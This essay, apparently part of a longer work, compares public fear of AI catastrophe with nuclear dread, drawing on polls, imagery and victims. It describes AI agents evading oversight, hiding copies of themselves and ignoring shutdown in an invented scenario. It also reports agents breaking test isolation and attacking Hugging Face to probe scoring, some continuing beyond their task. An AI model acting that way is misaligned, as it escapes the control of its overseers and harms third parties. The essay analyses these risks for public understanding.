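Ratings produce the smallest gap because people can be concerned about everything at once. In April 2023 a quarter of Americans were at least somewhat concerned about an alien invasion ending the human race, and one in ten were concerned about all nine causes YouGov listed. Before naming any cause, YouGov asked how concerned people were about the end of the human race in general, and only 43 percent were concerned. When it later asked about nuclear weapons ending the human race, 66 percent were. Logically, people should be at least as concerned about the human race ending from any cause as about it ending from one particular cause. Naming a cause evidently makes people more willing to say they are concerned,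 which inflates the figures for both nuclear weapons and AI.

In August 2025, YouGov asked 1,128 citizens to pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list. "Robots / artificial intelligence" came fifth, behind nuclear war, climate change, a pandemic and an asteroid. Because respondents could pick only three causes, those who left out AI weren't necessarily unworried about it. Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to choose AI (18 against 12 percent), although Democrats were the more worried party a year later. This may be because 56 percent of Democrats had already used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12 percent of Republicans.

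The gap is widest when people have to think of the dangers themselves. Rethink Priorities, an American research organisation, asked 1,452 British adults to write down three things likely to cause human extinction within a hundred years (Elsey and Moss, 2024, *British public perception of existential risks*). Nine percent mentioned AI or robots, while 25 percent mentioned asteroids or other cosmic events, 42 percent mentioned nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction, and 75 percent mentioned war of some kind.

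The gap probably doesn't come from this survey being done in a different country and year from the American polls. When YouGov gave British people a list in 2023, 17 percent chose AI and 55 percent chose nuclear war, almost the same shares as among Americans two years later. Removing the list therefore roughly halved the share for AI. Elsey and Moss point out that the number of answers alone would have raised AI's share, since most of their respondents named three causes while YouGov's seem to have picked about two. They offer two tentative explanations. People may not think of AI on their own but find it plausible when it's suggested, or they may think of it but not mention it for fear of looking silly.

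On either explanation, AI was a weak fear in 2024 more because people seldom thought about it than because they disbelieved in the danger. Americans do not seem to have dismissed the idea of extinction by AI. In an earlier survey that Elsey and Moss cite, the median American respondent gave it a 15 percent chance of happening before 2100, although the most common answer was about 1 percent.

In April 2023, 60 percent of Americans under 30 were concerned about AI ending humanity, compared with 30 percent of those aged 65 and over. Concern about nuclear weapons did not vary with age, so young adults were nearly as concerned about AI as about nuclear weapons. People who had lived through the Cuban missile crisis were no more concerned about nuclear weapons than people born after the Soviet Union collapsed, which is hard to explain if nuclear concern depends on personal memory.

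### The warnings of September 2026

The polls of September 2026 followed a bad summer for the AI companies. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills, according to a report the evaluator METR published the next month. In September, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Coxon warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, publicly put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 percent, but judged that current models posed little risk.

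These warnings came from people who knew the technology from the inside, as the atomic scientists' warnings had in 1945. The heads of the companies gave warnings too. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk called for slower development. It also describes a poll for Politico, in which the London firm Public First questioned 2,064 American adults online on 13–15 September. Seventeen percent thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20 percent called the risk significant and 26 percent called it moderate. About half believed that AI leaders who gave such warnings meant them, while 26 percent thought the warnings were marketing.

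CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, updated on 18 September, reports that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. They wanted companies to slow development but not stop it. Quinnipiac's 73 percent figure came at the end of that month.

These polls can't establish that the warnings caused the concern, because each is a single round of interviews. The order of events fits that explanation, and Coxon and Hubinger did draw a lot of attention to the subject. But to isolate the effect of the warnings, a pollster would need to have asked the same question just before and just after them, preferably of the same people, as Lauriola and colleagues did with their Italian respondents in 2022. Even then, it would be hard to separate the effect of a resignation from the effects of the break-in at Hugging Face, the executives' statements and a midterm election campaign.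 Some of the rise among liberals could also have happened at any point in the previous three years.

In late September, 53 percent of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll that AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, barely changed from March. That is difficult to square with a general wave of alarm, even if people's views on human survival shifted over the summer.

Pollsters also choose when to ask about AI. Quinnipiac's release opens with the recent warnings about rogue AI agents, and YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed what the company called a series of warnings that week. If pollsters ask about AI mainly when it is in the news, their results will show worry at its peaks and miss the quieter months, just as people who remember the Cold War remember October 1962. September's worry about AI could fade as quickly as Italian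 searches for "nuclear war" did in 2022.

### What people think AI will do

Loss of control is only one of the things people fear about AI. Quinnipiac University asked people whether they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Fifty-two percent chose humans and 33 percent chose the agents. Many of the 73 percent who worried about human survival were therefore probably worried most about misuse. But CBS News found that most Americans also worried about rogue agents when they didn't have to choose between the two.

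The annual survey of American fears by Chapman University in California is useful because it measures how afraid people are of both war and AI. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears Wave 11 High to Low* (2025), 55.3 percent were afraid or very afraid of the United States becoming involved in another world war, and 53.7 percent of Russia using nuclear weapons. In the university's alphabetical list of results, 49.2 percent feared AI replacing people in the workforce, almost the same as the 49.8 percent who feared North Korea using nuclear weapons.

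AI entered Chapman's top ten fears for the first time in 2026, as a harm to politics and the economy rather than a danger to human survival. Another world war still ranked higher. Chapman collected its answers in the spring, before the break-in at Hugging Face and the September warnings, so the ranking doesn't reflect any effect they had. It is still the nearest thing to a direct comparison from 2026, but it is imperfect because AI wrecking elections and a third world war are events on very different scales.

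People can also fear AI's effects on politics and jobs without a theory about machines with goals of their own, just as an earlier generation of parents worried about strontium-90 in milk without needing a theory of deterrence. Present harms may turn out to be what usually gets people thinking about advanced AI, but there is little evidence so far that people who start by worrying about jobs go on to worry about loss of control.

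### Fear or agreement

Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the Politico poll. But Public First had asked how high the risk was, and a person can calmly call a risk significant, much as Fiske's friend accepted the odds of her cancer.

A better measure of emotion comes from YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 citizens between 31 March and 2 April to tick every word that described how they felt about advances in AI. "Cautious" came first with 54 percent, followed by "concerned" with 47 percent. "Scared" got 23 percent, the same as "hopeful", so at least half of the people who were concerned did not call themselves scared. The question covered AI in general, and people answered it before the summer, so more of them may have been scared by September. But nearly a quarter of a population is a lot of people, and the claim that nobody feels anything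 about AI was already wrong in the spring. Forty-six percent expected AI to have negative effects on society and 28 percent expected negative effects on their own lives, a gap that should close if the danger would kill everybody.

Some of the agreement is also shallow. Android Central, a technology site, reported in a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day. The story covered a Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults in October 2025, in which 61 percent also thought it at least somewhat likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence. If both results are accurate, at least a tenth of Americans agreed with both statements. The two views can be consistent, since a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than people. But Harris's argument for the danger depends on machines becoming far more competent than humans, and a majority of Americans thought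 they probably never would. If they meant it, their calm about loss of control fits that belief.

People who accept the danger but stay calm matter most here, and one poll comes close to measuring how many there are. The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6 percent put AI among their two most important issues. Twenty-five percent of all respondents thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two.

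By subtraction, about 2 percent of voters both expected extinction and treated AI as a leading issue. The other 4 percent who listed AI were presumably thinking of something else, such as jobs. This counts against the suggestion that people dread AI once they think the danger is likely, because more than nine in ten of the voters who thought it likely still ranked other issues first. The Argument's analysts think the danger stays theoretical for voters until they see its effects in their own lives.

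"Don't care" is too strong, though. The voters could have been thinking of an extinction centuries away, or have concluded, like many Americans in the 1980s, that they could do nothing about it. It is also sensible to rank the cost of living above extinction when answering a question about politics if no candidate offers to prevent extinction. Nuclear war was not always prominent either, since only 2 percent of Americans brought it up unprompted in 1969. If The Argument's voters picked their issues from a list, AI's 6 percent is somewhat inflated by comparison, because a list reminds people of dangers. Even so, AI in the early summer of 2026 was about as prominent as nuclear war was in a quiet year, and much less prominent than nuclear war was at the height of the Cuban missile crisis in 1962.

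Evidence about what people do is scarcer. The Chicago interviewers of 1962 asked people what they had done differently because of Cuba. For AI, the nearest substitute is support for policy, which is common. In the Politico poll, 48 percent wanted to pause development and 31 percent wanted to continue it. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86 percent said AI companies should have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed them down. Respondents give up nothing by expressing such support, as with support for bomb shelters in the early 1960s. Still, Rabinowitch and Urey had counted on fear to produce a demand for controls, and a large majority of Americans already favour controls on AI although most of them do not seem very frightened.

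## What did the mushroom cloud give the imagination that AI lacks?

In the early summer of 2026, most American voters who thought AI was likely to cause human extinction still left it out of their top issues. One possible reason is that they had nothing to picture. A picture makes a disaster easier to recall and therefore makes it seem likelier, an effect known as the availability heuristic. It also gives people a rough idea of the disaster's scale. Perhaps most importantly, people who have seen another city in ruins can imagine their own street in the same state.

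The mushroom cloud seems an ideal image of nuclear danger because it shows a single, obviously huge event with one cause, in one place. A child can recognise it without knowing anything about uranium or deterrence. But people had to learn to see it that way, and it did not always frighten them.

### Learning to read a cloud

An amateur with a smuggled camera took the photograph of the Nagasaki explosion that *Life* magazine printed on 20 August 1945. The scientific cameras had failed when the plane banked away from the blast. Hales (1991), in *The Atomic Sublime*, thinks a viewer at the time could have taken the blurred picture for a tornado, a dust storm or a fire at an oil refinery. The early photographs showed no ground and no city, so viewers couldn't judge the size of the cloud, and journalists had to tell them. *Newsweek* reported that the atoms of Nagasaki had risen 50,000 feet.

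Journalists did not settle on a mushroom at first. *Life* also called the cloud a waterspout and a white puff. William Laurence of the *New York Times*, the only journalist to fly over the Japanese targets, compared it to a meteor, a totem pole and a flower with creamy-white petals. According to Hales, the mushroom had become the fixed image by about 1953. Two years later, a government photographer at a test in Nevada caught the cloud the instant it looked most like a mushroom, with glowing cacti in the foreground.

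The first photographs did little to explain the bomb. Americans learned from print what it had done, then saw mushroom clouds so often that the shape alone reminded them. A picture of AI would probably also mean little until people had an event to connect it with.

### The pictures people did not see

The American military released no photographs of the explosions until 11 August 1945, according to Hariman and Lucaites in *Seeing the Bomb, Imagining the Future*. *Life* followed its pictures of the clouds with two pages on the conventional bombing of Yokohama and Kobe. It showed Hiroshima only after that, from so high up that Hales thinks the city looks hazy rather than destroyed.

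One man, the newspaper photographer Yoshito Matsushige, is known to have photographed Hiroshima from the ground on the day of the bombing. He reached Miyuki Bridge that morning and found schoolgirls with burned skin hanging from their bodies. He hesitated for about twenty minutes before he took a picture. Later he looked into a streetcar full of dead passengers and could not bring himself to photograph them. *Atomic testament* (Wargowski, 2025) reports that he pressed the shutter seven times in ten hours and that five pictures survived.

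Hardly anyone saw Matsushige's five photographs for seven years. The occupation authorities confiscated most photographs and film of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but they missed his negatives. A local evening paper printed his pictures during the occupation, and within six days the article was ruled a violation of the press code, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. After the occupation ended, the Japanese magazine *Asahi Gurafu* published them on 6 August 1952 and sold about 700,000 copies. *Life* printed two of the five on 29 September, according to the Nuclear Museum.

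Film took much longer to reach the public. *The Great Hiroshima Cover-Up* (Mitchell, 2011) describes how the Americans seized 26,000 feet of Japanese newsreel, and how four of the crew hid a copy in a ceiling and agreed to be ready for ten years of hard labour if anyone found it. An American unit under Daniel McGovern shot its own colour film in 1946, including hospital patients showing their burns. Between a fifth and a third of this film covers Hiroshima and Nagasaki, according to counts by Mitchell and by Shigesawa (2017) in *From the STINKO to the USSBS Motion Picture Project*. The military classified it, mainly because of the horror it showed, McGovern told Mitchell. American public television broadcast sixteen minutes of the Japanese footage in August 1970, but the public did not see the colour film until the early 1980s.

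These dates do not fit the idea that pictures of the injured produced America's nuclear dread. The share of Americans who expected a world war peaked in March 1951, eighteen months before *Life* published Matsushige's photographs. The 1970 broadcast came during the long quiet after the test ban treaty and did not end it. John Hersey's *Hiroshima* (1946) succeeded in telling Americans about the injured much earlier, but it did so in words, not pictures.

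Pictures can still frighten the people who see them. In *Sensitizing People by Making the Abstract Concrete*, Granberg and Faye (1972) found that the film broadcast in 1970 made viewers more anxious about nuclear war, less keen to survive one, and less tolerant of casualties. But Fiske reports that it did not change viewers' preferences about nuclear policy.

Another experiment, *Effects of abstract and concrete antinuclear filmed presentations on participation*, compared two half-hour films. Some of its 254 students watched one about the aftermath of a nuclear explosion, others watched one presenting facts about missiles, and the rest saw no film. The researchers recorded who asked for more information and how many petition signatures each person collected. The type of film made no difference to either. The study is weakened by assigning whole classes rather than individuals to the films,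 and it measured action rather than fear. Still, it gives campaigners some reason to doubt that a vivid picture of an AI catastrophe would do much to mobilise people.

### Awe and souvenirs

Hariman and Lucaites argue that the mushroom cloud hides the people being hurt underneath it, which is an obvious objection to treating it as a source of dread. They also find the cloud too beautiful for its subject, almost symmetrical and glowing at the top. *Life* surrounded its many pictures of tests with pictures of technicians and control rooms, which suggested that competent people were in charge. Hariman and Lucaites think all this made the bomb easier to live with.

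Reporters' accounts of the tests give this some support. American television carried a Nevada test live in April 1952. A *Business Week* reporter who went to the desert that year wrote that half a million people might have been dead or dying if there had been a city under the cloud, "But that's not what you think at the time." The reporter thought "is that all?" and then felt wonder at a wave of glowing pink foam. By 1957 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the tests, was giving out a partial schedule so that tourists could plan their holidays around them.

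Clark County, which includes Las Vegas, put a mushroom cloud on its official seal, according to another Nuclear Museum page. Manufacturers sold Atomic Fireball sweets, and more recently a shop has offered a paperweight named after the first hydrogen bomb test. Peggy Rosenthal's 1991 essay on the cloud, which Hariman and Lucaites cite, describes a Disney film in which a fisherman tricks a huge, ugly atomic genie back into its bottle, which turns out to be a nuclear reactor.

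The cloud could also serve as a warning. Within months of the war's end, the cartoonist Robert Osborn drew it with a smirking skull on top, which PRINT's *The Cloud That Kills* calls the first protest image of the nuclear age. Hales also describes a more frightening set of pictures that began in 1952 with *Life*'s photographs from the ground and competed with the beautiful ones.

Hales, Hariman and Lucaites interpret images and captions, and they did not ask viewers how they felt. Their argument does fit Fiske's finding that Americans pictured damaged things more than injured people, as one might expect of a public that had seen many more pictures of clouds and ruins than of burned schoolgirls. But SANE made its case without a mushroom cloud in its advertisement with Dr. Spock.

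### Images older than the bomb

In *Nuclear Fear* (1988) and a later revision, the historian Spencer Weart offers another explanation for why the bomb took hold of people's imaginations, which is that it fit myths they already had. As Wellerstein summarises the argument, long before anyone split an atom, people told stories about rays that heal or kill, invisible plagues that harm even the unborn, and the end of the world. Scientists saw the connection early. When Frederick Soddy used the word "transmutation" for radioactive decay, Ernest Rutherford objected that people would take them for alchemists. By the early twentieth century, writers were already linking radioactivity with mad scientists and weapons that could destroy the world.

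Hales accepts that these images existed but doubts that they shaped what most Americans saw in 1945. *Life* could have drawn on the horror stories about science but instead showed scientists in white coats and tidy diagrams of atoms. The old stories were also partly hopeful, because the rays in them could also bring new life. Slovic, Flynn and Layman, in *Perceived Risk, Trust, and the Politics of Nuclear Waste*, think the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made fear prevail over hope by connecting the frightening images with something real.

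If Weart is right, AI should have some of the same advantages. Stories about rebellious machines are older than computers, and the genie that Disney used for the atom also appears when Americans describe AI. But no event has yet tied the frightening versions of these stories to AI as Hiroshima tied them to the atom.

### Glowing brains and pocket calculators

Picture editors illustrating AI usually choose a glowing brain, a humanoid robot or blue code. Better Images of AI, a project that offers free alternatives, objects that these science-fiction pictures mislead people about what the technology can do and make its present effects on society harder to understand. The project wants pictures that are accurate rather than frightening, and it may be hard for a picture to be both. An accurate photograph of AI would show a data centre or somebody typing at a laptop, neither of which looks dangerous.

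Stock pictures of AI don't evoke much dread either. A glowing brain shows no victims and no location. A robot with red eyes looks threatening, but most people who worry about losing control of AI would say it shows the wrong threat. Harris had to disavow his own image of a robot army for this reason.

People's own images of AI are friendlier still. Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues asked about 12,000 Americans between May 2023 and August 2024 for the best metaphor for how AI works (*From tools to thieves*, 2025). The most common answers were a tool, such as a calculator or a Swiss Army knife (10 percent), a brain (10 percent) and a search engine (9 percent). Eight percent said a robot, and some of them mentioned the Terminator. Four percent chose a genie or another mysterious being. Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, compared AI to a thief.

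The researchers also scored each metaphor for warmth, using a language model to measure whether its wording was closer to a list of warm words or a list of cold ones. Average warmth rose by 41 percent over the period, as people increasingly compared AI to friends, teachers and assistants. The scoring is crude, though, and counted "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm.

Slovic and colleagues had done something similar for nuclear waste, asking 3,334 people in four surveys for the first thoughts or images that came to mind about an underground waste repository. Of exactly 10,000 answers, more than 56 percent fell into two thoroughly negative categories. "Dangerous" came up 539 times, "death" 306 times and "safe" 37 times. Positive images, including mentions of jobs and money, made up about 3.5 percent of the answers. In Nevada, where the government wanted to build the repository,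 more than 90 percent of the people who rated their first image as very negative said they would vote against it.

Participants in the two studies answered different questions, so the results don't show that people have horrible images of nuclear waste and pleasant ones of AI. Cheng and colleagues asked how AI *works*, and someone asked how a nuclear reactor works might also give a harmless image, such as a big kettle. The question in the waste study was also about a specific facility that might leak. A fairer comparison would use the first images that come to mind about "losing control of AI", which might be much darker. Cheng and colleagues also finished collecting their answers two years before the warnings of September 2026. Their study does show what comes to mind when the question does not mention danger, which is how people encounter AI on most days.

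### A circle on a map

Wellerstein built a website called NUKEMAP that lets people simulate a nuclear explosion in their own city. It opens on a map of a large city near the user, and the user chooses a weapon and detonates it. Circles then show how far the blast, heat and radiation would reach, and the site uses the local population to estimate how many people would be killed or injured. When he described it in 2016, about 10,000 people were using it each day. On the seventieth anniversary of Hiroshima, hundreds of thousands of people simulated the Hiroshima bomb on their own cities.

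Readers can do the arithmetic roughly by hand. The distance at which a blast does a given amount of damage grows with about the cube root of the energy released. A warhead of nearly one megaton has about 64 times the energy of the Hiroshima bomb, and the cube root of 64 is 4, so its circle of damage is four times as wide and covers sixteen times the area. Readers can also mark the places from Matsushige's day on the map. The streetcar with the dead passengers was about 200 metres from the point below the explosion, Miyuki Bridge was 2.3 kilometres away, and his own house, damaged but still standing, was 2.7 kilometres away.

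In an invented example of losing control of AI, a company lets AI agents write its software and run its data centres. They do it well, so banks, hospitals and a few governments buy the same service. Over several months, the agents work out which of their actions people check, and store copies of themselves where nobody looks. Meanwhile, trains still run and salaries still arrive. Then some engineers try to switch off a group of agents, and the commands have no effect. The backup systems depend on the same agents, and nobody knows how long this has been the case.

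| What the reader can see | NUKEMAP circle | Written scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Their own city, street by street | Data centres somewhere, with effects anywhere |
| Moment | One detonation | Months without a clear turning point |
| Size | A radius and an estimated death toll | Whatever the writer decides |
| Their own position | Inside or outside the circle | A satisfied customer until late |
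| How it came about | Nothing | Most of the story |

The last row shows an advantage of the scenario. NUKEMAP covers only what happens if the bomb goes off, as Wellerstein says, and leaves out why anyone would fire it and how likely that is. A written scenario can make a reader think that the first steps have already happened, which a circle on a map can't do.

Loss of control to AI is hard to draw because it could end in very different ways. People often attribute the difficulty to the number of ways it could happen, but nuclear war could also start in many ways, such as a false alarm, a border war that escalates or a leader's misjudgement. All of these would end in destruction that can be drawn as the same circle on a map. If AI killed people with a disease, a picture of the result would look like a pandemic. If it only took over the decisions, the picture might show an ordinary city on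 a weekday. An illustrator has to choose one of these endings, and none of them is recognisably about AI.

AI also acts inside computers. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, a photographer in the server room would have seen nothing unusual.

The nuclear picture's advantage has limits too. A circle on a map shows the damage from one bomb, but a large nuclear war would involve hundreds or thousands, followed by fallout and perhaps famine. Wellerstein reports that users are often surprised by what a nuclear explosion *can't* do. Some presumably feel better when they find that their house is outside the circle.

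### Fear without a picture

Radiation is the best test of whether dread needs a picture, because nobody can see, smell or feel it at the levels that worry most people. Slovic and colleagues asked people how far they would want to live from various facilities, including a nuclear-waste repository that did not exist. People typically answered 200 miles for the repository, twice the distance for a chemical-waste landfill. Their most common associations with the repository were also mostly words like "dangerous" and "pollution" rather than scenes they could draw.

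One reply, which Slovic and colleagues make themselves, is that people's images of radiation came from the bomb. In earlier research, people's descriptions of a "typical reactor accident" resembled the aftermath of a nuclear war. If the fear of waste came from Hiroshima, it isn't an example of fear without a picture.

Some of the fear of radiation is older than Hiroshima, however. Wellerstein found that a California doctor coined the word "radiophobia" in 1903 for an undue fear of X-rays, so some people were evidently afraid of them four decades before the bomb. Even then, people could see the harm, though not the rays themselves, because X-ray operators often had scarred and mangled hands.

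Invisibility may even make a danger worse. The sociologist Kai Erikson, whom Slovic and colleagues quote, observed that a radiation accident has no end, because contamination stays in the ground and in people's bodies and nobody ever sounds an all-clear. Losing control of an AI system could also have no clear end, since people who suspected it had copied itself could never be sure they had found every copy.

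People can dread something they cannot picture, though a picture helps. Parents in 1959 could not see strontium-90 in a glass of milk, but scientists could measure it, newspapers could print the results, and people knew what leukaemia was. Someone who wonders today whether AI is slipping out of human control has no comparable number to look up and no symptom to watch for in their children.

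## Does it matter that AI catastrophe has no victims yet?

The bombs of August 1945 killed well over a hundred thousand people, but a year later few Americans could have named a victim. On 31 August 1946 *The New Yorker* gave a whole issue to John Hersey's article "Hiroshima". In a note to readers, which the website Muckraker Farm (1946) reproduces, the editors explained that few people had yet grasped how destructive the weapon was.

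Hersey had spent three weeks interviewing survivors that May, according to The National WWII Museum's *The Legacy of John Hersey’s “Hiroshima”*. He wrote about six of them: a clerk, a tailor's widow, two doctors, a German priest and the Methodist minister Kiyoshi Tanimoto. The issue sold out almost at once, and the book version sold more than three million copies, as The Millions' *An Invitation to Hesitate* (2016) recounts.

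The evidence of how the article affected readers comes mainly from their letters. Literary Hub's *The New Yorker Article Heard Round the World* quotes a college student who wrote, "I had never thought of the people in the bombed cities as individuals." A young scientist from the Manhattan Project, which had built the bomb, wept as he read and was ashamed of having celebrated the bombing with a champagne dinner.

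The letters came from readers who were moved enough to write, so they can't show how a typical American reacted. They also express pity and shame, which are about what had already happened to other people, whereas dread is about what might happen next. Less than four months after the article appeared, Bernard Baruch complained that Americans found the bomb less and less threatening. Hersey clearly changed what his readers knew, but there is little evidence that he made the country more afraid.

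### The fishermen and the shoppers

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, and white ash fell on a Japanese tuna boat, the *Lucky Dragon*, well outside the danger zone. All 23 crew members were ill the next day, according to *Bikini*, a history of the test and its aftermath. The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in a Tokyo hospital on 23 September. About 500 people had gathered outside the hospital, and politicians, scientists and radio commentators across Japan condemned the United States.

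By then a mass movement already existed. In May, housewives in Tokyo's Suginami district had started a petition against hydrogen bombs, carrying it around in their shopping baskets. A quarter of a million people signed within a month and 20 million by the end of 1955, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Housewives and Fishmongers Defeat the US Nuclear Establishment*. Other accounts give 32 million, about a third of Japan's population.

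Kuboyama died four months after the campaign began, so his death can't have started it. The crew's illness may have, but so may the contaminated fish. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi told Distillations, a science history magazine, that the test made people realise contamination could reach them through their food, water and air. A shopper in Suginami could now imagine bringing home fish tainted by the same fallout that had made the fishermen ill.

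The campaign also renewed interest in the damage to Hiroshima and Nagasaki (Nishimoto, 1995, *History of Hiroshima*). Japanese readers had been able to see Matsushige's photographs of burned schoolgirls since August 1952, but no movement of this size had followed. The inhabitants of Rongelap, an atoll 180 kilometres from Bikini, had more acute symptoms than the fishermen, yet the fishermen became the campaign's cause. Victims seem to frighten people most when they can imagine themselves in the same position.

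Kuboyama was also a victim of a weapons test, not a war. The petitioners still demanded a ban on the bombs themselves, so people can extend their fear of one harm to a larger, similar one.

### Pity without dread

Tanimoto, the minister in Hersey's article, organised a group for young women whose faces the bomb had scarred. He and Norman Cousins, who edited the *Saturday Review*, raised money to bring some of them to the United States for plastic surgery. Doctors examined 37 candidates in April 1955 and chose 25, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center. Newspapers called them the Hiroshima Maidens. Time's *Young Ladies of Japan* reported that one of them, Shigeko, had already had twenty operations in Tokyo.

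The State Department worried that sympathy for the women would encourage activism against nuclear weapons, but according to The Independent, the visit let the United States present itself as a source of pioneering medicine. History of Japanese in NY's *The Hiroshima Maidens (1950s)* criticises the publicity for suggesting that American compassion could make up for the bomb. The visit probably did more in Japan. Nishimoto's *Hiroshima Girls, Part 2* (1996) credits the women with moving the Japanese government to give survivors more support.

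The women prompted Americans to ask what the bombing had been like, according to the Hiroshima Peace Media Center's *Hatsuko Yokoyama watches over “Hiroshima Maidens”*. But the evidence that Americans' feelings changed comes from press coverage and later recollections, and nobody seems to have polled people before and after. An American who read about the women could feel sorry for them, give money and be glad that the surgeons were helping without thinking that the same thing could happen in the United States.

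### Rokia and the three million

Psychologists call the idea behind Hersey's method the identifiable victim effect, the claim that one named person moves people more than a statistic does. A standard example is "Baby Jessica", a child who fell into a well in Texas in 1987. The public donated over $700,000 for her.

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006), in *Sympathy and callousness*, tested the claim with real money. They paid people on a university campus in Pennsylvania five one-dollar bills for filling in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a poor seven-year-old girl from Mali. Others gave statistics, such as food shortages affecting more than three million children in Malawi. People sealed whatever they wanted to give in an envelope.

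In the first experiment, half the participants also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. A later experiment put Rokia and the statistics in the same letter.

| What people read | Average gift, first experiment (121 people) | Average gift, later experiment (159 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
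| Rokia and statistics together | Not tested | $1.43 |
| The lesson, then Rokia | $1.36 | Not tested |
| The lesson, then statistics | $1.26 | Not tested |

Telling people about millions of other hungry children reduced the average gift by 40 percent. The lesson made people treat the two appeals more equally, but only because they gave less to Rokia. Small and colleagues concluded that thinking carefully weakens sympathy for an individual without creating any for a crowd.

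Their theory is that Rokia attracts more money because she arouses more feeling. But in the first experiment, participants' ratings of how upset, sympathetic and touched they felt did not differ significantly between the two letters. Feelings did correlate more strongly with gifts among people who read only about Rokia (0.55, compared with 0.33 to 0.39 in the other groups). That is suggestive, but weaker support than the dollar amounts.

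Later research has also cast doubt on the dollar amounts. Seyoung Lee and Thomas Feeley pooled the available experiments in 2016 and found an average correlation of only about 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping, which means identification accounted for about a quarter of one percent of the variation in how much people helped. The average gap was about a tenth of a standard deviation (the usual measure of how widely people's answers spread), whereas the gap in the first Rokia experiment was more than eight times as large.

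Maier, Wong and Feldman repeated the Rokia experiments in 2023 and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in a database of replications, lists the attempt as failed. The estimated share of variation due to identification was zero, with an upper limit of 0.3 percent. The researchers asked for hypothetical donations, though, and people may be more even-handed with imaginary money, so Small and colleagues could still have been right about their own participants. Even so, the failed replication makes a large general effect hard to believe.

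Even a large effect would explain less about AI than campaigners might hope. Rokia was already hungry, and donors could help her without being in danger themselves. People who dread losing control of AI fear future harm to themselves and their families, whom they already know by name.

### Victims of a different harm

Artificial intelligence does have named victims. In 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager, sued OpenAI over his death, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to it. Futurism reported in October 2026 that other families had sued Character.AI, which offers AI companions, over the deaths of underage users.

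Officials responded quickly. In September 2025 the attorneys general of California and Delaware wrote to OpenAI's board about how its products dealt with children, according to Insurance Journal's *California AG Encouraged by OpenAI’s Stance on Chatbot Harms* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also wanted the company to verify users' ages. *Too Much Chatter* (2025), a review by the law firm Kelley Drye, quotes a California bill from the same month that called letting children use companion chatbots without adequate protections "a reckless social experiment".

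These deaths are not examples of loss of control, because the suits are about how a product responded to a vulnerable person. A parent could be very frightened of chatbots and still find the idea of a machine takeover absurd.

The *Lucky Dragon* suggests that fear of AI harming children might still lead to fear of AI catastrophe, because both involve an AI system doing something its makers say they didn't want. But the American campaign against fallout lost most of its force once a treaty moved the tests underground. Age checks and better safeguards for children could likewise address parents' worries without addressing the risk of catastrophe.

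### An attack with no casualties

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is much closer to the feared event. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents in its hacking test from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, and some carried on after recognising that the attack was outside their task.

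The agents had misunderstood the scoring, and their efforts did not improve their results, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). They obtained some private data, but nobody was hurt. OpenAI's security monitoring raised the alarm on 19 July, eight days after the agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI then began shutting down the tests.

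For a few days, AI systems pursued a goal that nobody had given them, though they could still be stopped once people noticed. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world, meaning a survivable event that reveals a greater danger of the same kind. A writer for Lawfare, a website on law and national security, accepted that the attack was real but thought OpenAI had turned a crisis into an advertisement for how powerful its models were.

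Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). He argues that the company is a "public nuisance" under state law because it misled and endangered the public by developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards. He calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Bonta's case rests largely on danger to the public, so the state could act without waiting for anyone to die.

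It is less clear that the public felt much. The best evidence comes from *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) by Engagious, a firm that tests political messages. In late July, the firm showed focus groups of conservatives and liberals a script about AI risk that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found the warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For new sessions in August, the firm replaced the warnings with a simple account of the break-in. Most participants had never heard of it, and many were horrified. Catastrophes that had sounded like guesswork in July now seemed plausible to them.

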